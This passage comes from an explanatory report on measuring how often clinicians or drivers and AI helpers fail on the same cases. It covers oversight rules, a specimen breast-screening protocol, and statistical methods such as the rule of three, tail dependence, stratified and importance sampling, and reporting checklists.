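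Both designs have ethical limits, because delaying or removing a helper already known to save lives could harm patients. Archived cases and simulators avoid that risk, though people may behave differently when no patient is involved. If a hospital does switch the helper off, a second reader can check the results. The first test also has to happen before the helper is introduced, because nobody can measure people's earlier skill afterwards. METR had trouble finding developers willing to work without AI, which suggests that unaided tests also get harder to arrange once people have the helper.

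### What existing rules and guidelines require

As of late 2026, the main frameworks cover only parts of this design. In AI Frontiers, Morey and colleagues write that the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act call for human oversight but don't examine how AI changes people's decisions. Morey and colleagues promote their own testing method, so they have an interest in finding a gap. Article 14 does say that overseers should be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but it doesn't prescribe an experiment to test whether they can. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14, don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

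Medicine has more detailed guidelines, but they are mainly about what researchers should report. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care* (2026), the guidelines for early clinical studies (DECIDE-AI) emphasise human factors and signs of harm, and those for trials (SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI) emphasise the software version, how people interact with the AI, and differences between its original data and new data. A trial can follow such guidelines without testing whether doctors lose skill.

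The official braking tests described earlier measure how the car performs without a driver who might intervene. They provide the AI-alone comparison, and the newer ones include tests in the dark, but they don't show how drivers respond when the system fails.

Researchers have proposed broader evaluations. *MDEF-AI* (2026) would have hospitals record the case mix and clinicians' earlier use of AI, and measure automation bias. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* (2026) recommends assessing recovery from failures and whether doctors keep their skills. Current evaluations fall well short of these proposals. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (2026) found 13 reports on AI agents in nursing, and only two included tests of nurses and AI working together on live tasks.

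### A specimen protocol for breast screening

This protocol is for a screening programme with several clinics that is about to introduce an AI helper.

| Step | What to do |
|---|---|
| Define failure | The helper fails if it does not mark the cancer in the right place before the reader decides. The reader fails by not recalling the woman. Count false alarms separately, and record why any output is missing. |
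| Collect cases | Use old mammograms with at least two years of registry follow-up. Include healthy women, cancers that screening found and cancers that it missed. |
| Label difficulty | Ask radiologists from outside the programme to read every case alone and unaided. Use the share who miss each cancer. |
| Label novelty | Record whether the helper's training data included the scanner and type of patient, and how often each reader has seen that type of cancer. |
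| Test the helper alone | Run one fixed version on every case and save its output. |
| Introduce it in stages | Choose half of the clinics at random to start now. The others start after a year. |
| Test reliance | In clinics with the helper, switch it on or off at random for whole batches of mammograms. Slip the test cases into these batches, keeping cancers at 1% or less, and give no running feedback. |
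| Test skill | Before the start, and again after six and 12 months, give readers in all clinics a new set of equally difficult cases to read unaided. |
| Protect patients and staff | Get readers' consent in advance. Keep two human readers for every real patient. Stop any recall of a fictitious patient before it leaves the clinic, and don't use the scores to discipline anyone. |
| Report | For each level of difficulty and novelty, give the misses by the helper, by unaided readers, and by aided readers when the helper was right and when it was wrong. Give the joint failure rate with and without the helper, then weight the results by the programme's real case mix. |

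## Estimating rare joint failures from limited data

An evaluation like the one for breast screening records whether the AI and the person were each right on each case. The calculations are simple when both fail often. Most of the difficulty comes from joint failures too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size.

### The two-by-two table

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that each hospital count these pairs of outcomes on its own cases before it adopts a language model. Clinicians record a diagnosis before they see the model's answer, and evaluators then sort the cases into four groups. The paper's invented audit of 1,000 cases gives this table:

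| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The clinicians and the model were both wrong on 15 of 1,000 cases, a joint failure rate of 1.5%. If their errors were independent, the rate would be 9.5% × 7.5%, or 0.71%, so the excess joint error (the covariance derived earlier) is 0.79 percentage points. Clinicians were right on 60 of the 75 cases the model got wrong, or 80%, and on 91% of the cases it got right.

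The joint failure rate alone doesn't show whether the errors overlap more than chance would predict. Two readers who each err independently on about 12% of cases would also both fail on about 1.5% of them.

Excess joint error is tiny whenever failures are rare, even if they nearly always coincide. Suppose a doctor and an AI each misread one X-ray in 10,000, and nine times in ten it is the same X-ray. The excess is only 0.009 percentage points, far below the 0.79 in the audit, where just a fifth of the model's errors coincided with a clinician's. Dividing the joint failure rate by the rate expected under independence instead gives a ratio that must be small when failures are common. The ratio is 9,000 for the rare X-ray errors and 2.1 in the audit, but it cannot exceed 2 if each party errs on half of the cases, even if their errors always coincide.

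Human accuracy on cases the AI gets wrong directly measures how well people can correct it, but not how often they need to. The estimate is also imprecise because it comes from few cases. With 60 correct answers out of 75, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 87%.

Shi and colleagues draw attention to the two cells where the parties disagree. Someone who always knew which party to believe would make 60 fewer errors in the audit than the better party, which is the number of cases in the smaller cell. If the two error rates stay the same, each extra joint failure removes one case from each cell, so there is less to gain from combining the parties.

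None of these figures shows whether the clinician and the model gave the same wrong answer. This matters because two different wrong diagnoses at least alert the hospital to a problem. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) describes a measure called misclassification agreement, which compares how often two parties choose the same wrong answer with how often they would by chance.

Even a 1,000-case audit leaves the joint failure rate quite uncertain, with an interval from 0.9% to 2.5%. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if joint failures exceed 1.2 times the rate expected under independence, and treating the audit as too small if the interval includes that threshold. By their calculation, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, compared with 60% of audits with 20,000.

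### Do the hardest cases coincide?

A table of right and wrong answers treats a case that one doctor in ten misreads like one that nine in ten misread, if the doctor in the study happened to get both wrong. With several readings per case, evaluators can rank the cases by difficulty and compare the top of the two rankings. Define

T(q) = P(case is among the hardest q% for people | it is among the hardest q% for the AI)

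If the rankings are unrelated, T(q) is q%. Suppose a hospital ranks 10,000 X-rays and 30 of the AI's hardest 100 are also among the doctors' hardest 100. T(1) is then 30%, compared with 1% if the rankings were unrelated.

Statisticians use the same measure for floods and market crashes. *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution* (2025) calls it the conditional exceedance probability. Its limit as q approaches zero is called the tail dependence coefficient, which is zero if the most extreme values of the two variables eventually stop coinciding.

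An ordinary correlation doesn't determine this limit. The table shows T(q) for two difficulty scores that follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5.

| Hardest share | T(q) if unrelated | T(q) if normal, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% |

The overlap keeps falling towards zero. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) gives a formula for another distribution, Student's t, which produces more extreme values. With the same correlation and three degrees of freedom, its overlap levels off at about 31%. An evaluator who knew only the correlation could therefore badly misjudge how often the hardest cases coincide.

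The two can still be dependent when the limit is zero. In the normal example, the overlap among the hardest 0.1% of cases is about 54 times what chance would give. *Nonparametric estimation of extremal dependence* (2014) describes a second coefficient for this situation, which measures the dependence that remains as T(q) approaches its limit. An evaluation with a few thousand cases can't get near the limit, so it should report T(q) at one or two practical levels, such as 10% and 1%.

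Noise in the difficulty scores usually makes T(q) too low. Suppose the same 100 of 10,000 X-rays are truly the hardest for both the doctors and the AI. Each X-ray has only a few readings, so 40 of the 100 miss the doctors' measured top 100 by chance, and 40 independently miss the AI's. About 0.6 × 0.6 × 100, or 36, will appear in both lists, so the measured overlap will be about 36% instead of the true 100%.

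Evaluators can estimate the noise by splitting the doctors at random into two panels and comparing each panel's hardest cases. If the panels overlap by only 36%, then a 36% overlap between doctors and AI is about the highest that evaluators could expect to measure with such scores. More readings per case would reduce the noise. They would also break ties, since five doctors can produce only six different scores.

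Noise in the answer key pushes T(q) up instead. If the key is wrong for an X-ray, correct readings of it are marked wrong, so the X-ray ranks among the hardest cases for both people and the AI. Evaluators should check the labels of cases in both top groups before interpreting the overlap.

Noise also makes a weak relationship hard to interpret. NIST's *New Report* describes an analysis in which question writers' difficulty ratings for science questions were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for 22 language models. Different questions may be hard for people and for models, or the writers may have misjudged what people find hard.

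### Why rare failures need so many cases

If the true rate of joint failures is p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a test with no joint failures puts a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the rate. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a joint failure, and ruling out 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. A single joint failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so ruling out 1 in 1,000 would then take about 4,700 cases.

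Drug safety researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 60 of the 3,000 cases showed faint fractures, the bound for those 60 is 3/60, or 5%. This is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower.

Measuring a rate takes many more cases than ruling one out. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, give the standard formula. To estimate a rate p to within a fraction β of its value with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about

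n = (1.96² / β²) × (1 − p) / p

For a rate of 1 in 1,000 and a margin of 20%, that is about 96,000 cases.

### Testing more hard cases than occur in practice

If most joint failures happen on hard cases, evaluators can save effort by testing more of those cases and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose doctors from outside the trial judge that 2% of a hospital's X-rays show faint fractures and the rest are clear. A random sample of 3,000 would contain about 60 faint ones. If it produced three joint failures, the interval for the joint failure rate would run from 0.2 to 2.9 per 1,000, too wide to be much use. The hospital instead tests 1,000 faint X-rays and 2,000 clear ones.

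| | Clear | Faint |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real X-rays | 98% | 2% |
| X-rays tested | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Joint failures | 0 | 50 |
| Joint failure rate | 0% | 5% |

The raw rate of 50 in 3,000, or 17 per 1,000, is far too high because a third of the test was faint. Weighting each group by its real share gives 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 1 per 1,000. The standard error comes from

SE² = sum over groups of share² × rate × (1 − rate) / cases tested

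The standard error here is 0.00014, which gives a 95% confidence interval (±1.96 standard errors) of 0.7 to 1.3 per 1,000. A random sample would need about 53,000 X-rays to be as precise.

The upper end of that interval is too low, because the formula assumes that zero observed failures on clear X-rays means a true failure rate of zero. By the rule of three, the rate on clear X-rays could be as high as 1.5 per 1,000. Since clear X-rays make up 98% of the real mix, the overall rate could be about 2.7 per 1,000. Testing more faint X-rays would not reduce the uncertainty about clear ones.

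The hospital can close the gap without asking doctors to read tens of thousands of clear X-rays. A joint failure requires the AI to fail, so doctors need to read only the X-rays the AI gets wrong. Suppose the hospital has 30,000 archived clear X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, and the AI misreads 150. The hospital slips those 150 into doctors' ordinary work, and the doctors misread three. The joint failure rate on clear X-rays is then 3 in 30,000, or 0.1 per 1,000.

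The new overall estimate is 0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.05, or about 1.1 per 1,000. The standard error is 0.00015, so the interval is 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. A method better suited to a count as small as three would give an upper limit closer to 1.5.

The estimate and its interval assume that 2% of real X-rays show faint fractures. If the true share is 4%, the same test results imply a rate of 2.1 per 1,000, well outside the interval. More test cases would narrow the interval around the wrong number. The hospital should therefore include its uncertainty about this share in the interval. If the 2% came from finding ten faint fractures among 500 recent X-rays, the true share could plausibly be from 1.1% to 3.6%. That uncertainty alone would spread the estimate from about 0.6 to 1.9 per 1,000.

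Reweighting also assumes that the faint X-rays in the test resemble the faint ones in the clinic. If the hospital took them from its archive of missed fractures, they are probably harder to read than the clinic's, and the estimate will be too high even if the 2% is right.

### Importance sampling for automated vehicles

Engineers who test automated vehicles take this idea further. Instead of weighting a few groups, they give every simulated situation its own weight, an approach called importance sampling. If x is a situation, P(x) its probability in real traffic and Q(x) its probability in the test, then

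crash rate ≈ average of [P(x) / Q(x)] × [1 if the car crashes, 0 if not]

For example, if a dangerous cut-in happens once in 10,000 real lane changes but once in 10 simulated ones, each simulated crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash.

Zhao and colleagues tested a simulated car with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking this way. Their model of how drivers cut in was based on more than 170,000 recorded lane changes. The program searched for the settings that made dangerous cut-ins most informative. It estimated the crash rate after about 4,000 simulated miles, while natural driving would have taken 47 million miles to reach the same precision.

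Much of that saving comes from skipping the uneventful miles between lane changes. For near misses, the natural mileage was about 2,800 times the simulated mileage, but importance sampling reduced the number of lane changes only from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. That factor should be larger for crashes, which are rarer. A hospital whose test cases already come one at a time should expect savings closer to the reduction in lane changes than to the reduction in mileage.

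*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to whole trips. At each moment, the simulator identifies the nearby vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous moves more frequent. A trip's weight is the product of the weights of all these changes.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports that Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed about once every 330 miles in a simulated test town, compared with once every 333,000 miles for human drivers in Michigan. Because Autoware.Universe crashed so often, about 32,000 miles of ordinary simulation would have been enough to measure its crash rate to within 20%. Importance sampling matters more for systems that drive about as well as people, because their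 crashes are much rarer.

The case mix is again the weak point. The researchers tuned how often the simulated human drivers made mistakes so that their crashes would match real statistics. This partly explains why the simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real figure of 3.00, with a similar mix of crash types. The test also covered only daytime driving in fair weather with a 30 mph limit, so it left out the darkness, glare and highway speeds in the crashes described earlier.

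These simulations test only the vehicle. Testing a car that a driver must supervise also requires drivers, who are more attentive when hazards are frequent, and the weights can't correct for that.

### Ten readers are not ten times the evidence

Suppose ten doctors each read the same 300 X-rays, and none of the 3,000 readings is a joint failure. If the readings were independent, the 95% upper bound on the joint failure rate would be about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. That bound is too low if the doctors tend to miss the same fractures. If all ten always gave the same answer, the bound would be 3/300, or 1%. If instead a few doctors read thousands of X-rays, the result may reflect those particular doctors.

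One remedy is to bootstrap over both cases and people, as Shi and colleagues did for their individual-level results. A computer randomly draws new sets of cases and people from the originals, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result from those people's readings of those cases. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the results gives the interval. If the data contain no failures, however, every repetition gives zero, so evaluators still need an upper bound like 3/n.

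Another option is a mixed model, which gives each case a difficulty and each reader a level of skill, then estimates how much both vary. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend such models for AI benchmarks. They distinguish accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions, which is less certain. When its assumptions hold, the mixed model usually gives narrower intervals for accuracy on the wider set than simpler methods do.

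A mixed model can also give each case two difficulties, one for people and one for the AI, and estimate their correlation without the bias from noisy scores. But such models usually assume that difficulties follow a normal distribution. As the earlier table showed, this implies that the cases hardest for people and those hardest for the AI overlap less as the cutoff for "hardest" gets stricter. Evaluators should therefore compare the model's predictions with the joint failures they observed on the hardest cases.

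A majority vote removes some of the variation between readers, but it measures the accuracy of a group rather than of one reader. On the test set of factual questions used by Shi and colleagues, the majority of three unaided people was right 80.4% of the time, compared with 71.2% for individual answers. A table built from majority votes would understate how often a doctor working alone fails with the AI.

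### Weighting by severity

So far, a joint failure on a cracked toe has counted as much as one on a broken neck. To account for severity, evaluators can weight each failure by a measure of harm instead of counting it as 1. Zhao and colleagues, for example, weighted each simulated crash by the chance that it would cause a moderate to fatal injury, given the speed of impact.

There is often no such injury curve, and the choice of weights can then decide the result. Suppose one helper leads to ten joint failures per 10,000 patients, each a one-day delay in treatment, and another leads to two, both missed cancers. If a missed cancer counts as 20 delays, the second helper does four times as much harm. If it counts as four, the second helper does slightly less harm. Publishing the unweighted counts lets readers apply their own weights.

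Amoei and colleagues recommend a separate, stricter limit for cases of serious harm, so that many harmless successes can't offset a few disasters. Such a limit is harder to test. If serious harm is possible in 1% of cases, a 1,000-case audit will include only about ten such cases.

### Failures nobody has imagined

Reweighting can't account for a kind of case that the test left out. Suppose 0.1% of real X-rays show a new type of implant that hides fractures from both the doctor and the AI. If both fail on all of these, the X-rays would add 1 joint failure per 1,000, bringing the actual rate to nearly double the hospital's estimate of 1.1. If the test contained no such X-rays, the hospital has no result to multiply by their share. Importance sampling has the same limit, because its formula works only if the test can produce every situation in which a crash could happen.

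A simulator can still produce failures its designers didn't foresee. Liu and colleagues found that Autoware.Universe stopped unexpectedly at some roundabouts, and its developers fixed the fault. But a simulator can't reveal failures caused by conditions it doesn't include, such as fog.

The best protection is to add a random sample of real cases to the selected ones. By the rule of three, a random sample of n cases has about a 95% chance of including at least one example of a given kind that makes up 3/n of the total. A sample of 3,000 X-rays would probably include the new implant, but one example might not be enough for anyone to notice the pattern. The hospital also has to keep sampling after it adopts the helper, because the next new implant may not exist yet.

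### What to publish

According to Amoei and colleagues, current reporting standards for clinical AI don't appear to require any measure of whether people and AI err on the same cases. The four counts take little space and needn't identify anyone, even when privacy prevents the release of individual answers. A report on joint failure should include:

- the AI version, the definition of failure and any deadline for the answer;
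- the four counts for each level of difficulty and novelty, separately for people with and without the AI;
- the number of distinct cases and readers, and whether the counts come from individuals or majority votes;
- the number of missing or discarded answers in each group;
- the joint failure rate under the real case mix, where that mix came from, and how the rate changes under other plausible mixes;
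- a 95% interval that allows for repeated cases and readers, and an upper bound for any group with no joint failures;
- the overlap among the hardest 10% and 1% of cases, with the overlap between two panels of people for comparison;
- serious harms as a separate count, and any severity weights;
- the kinds of cases that the test is known to have left out.
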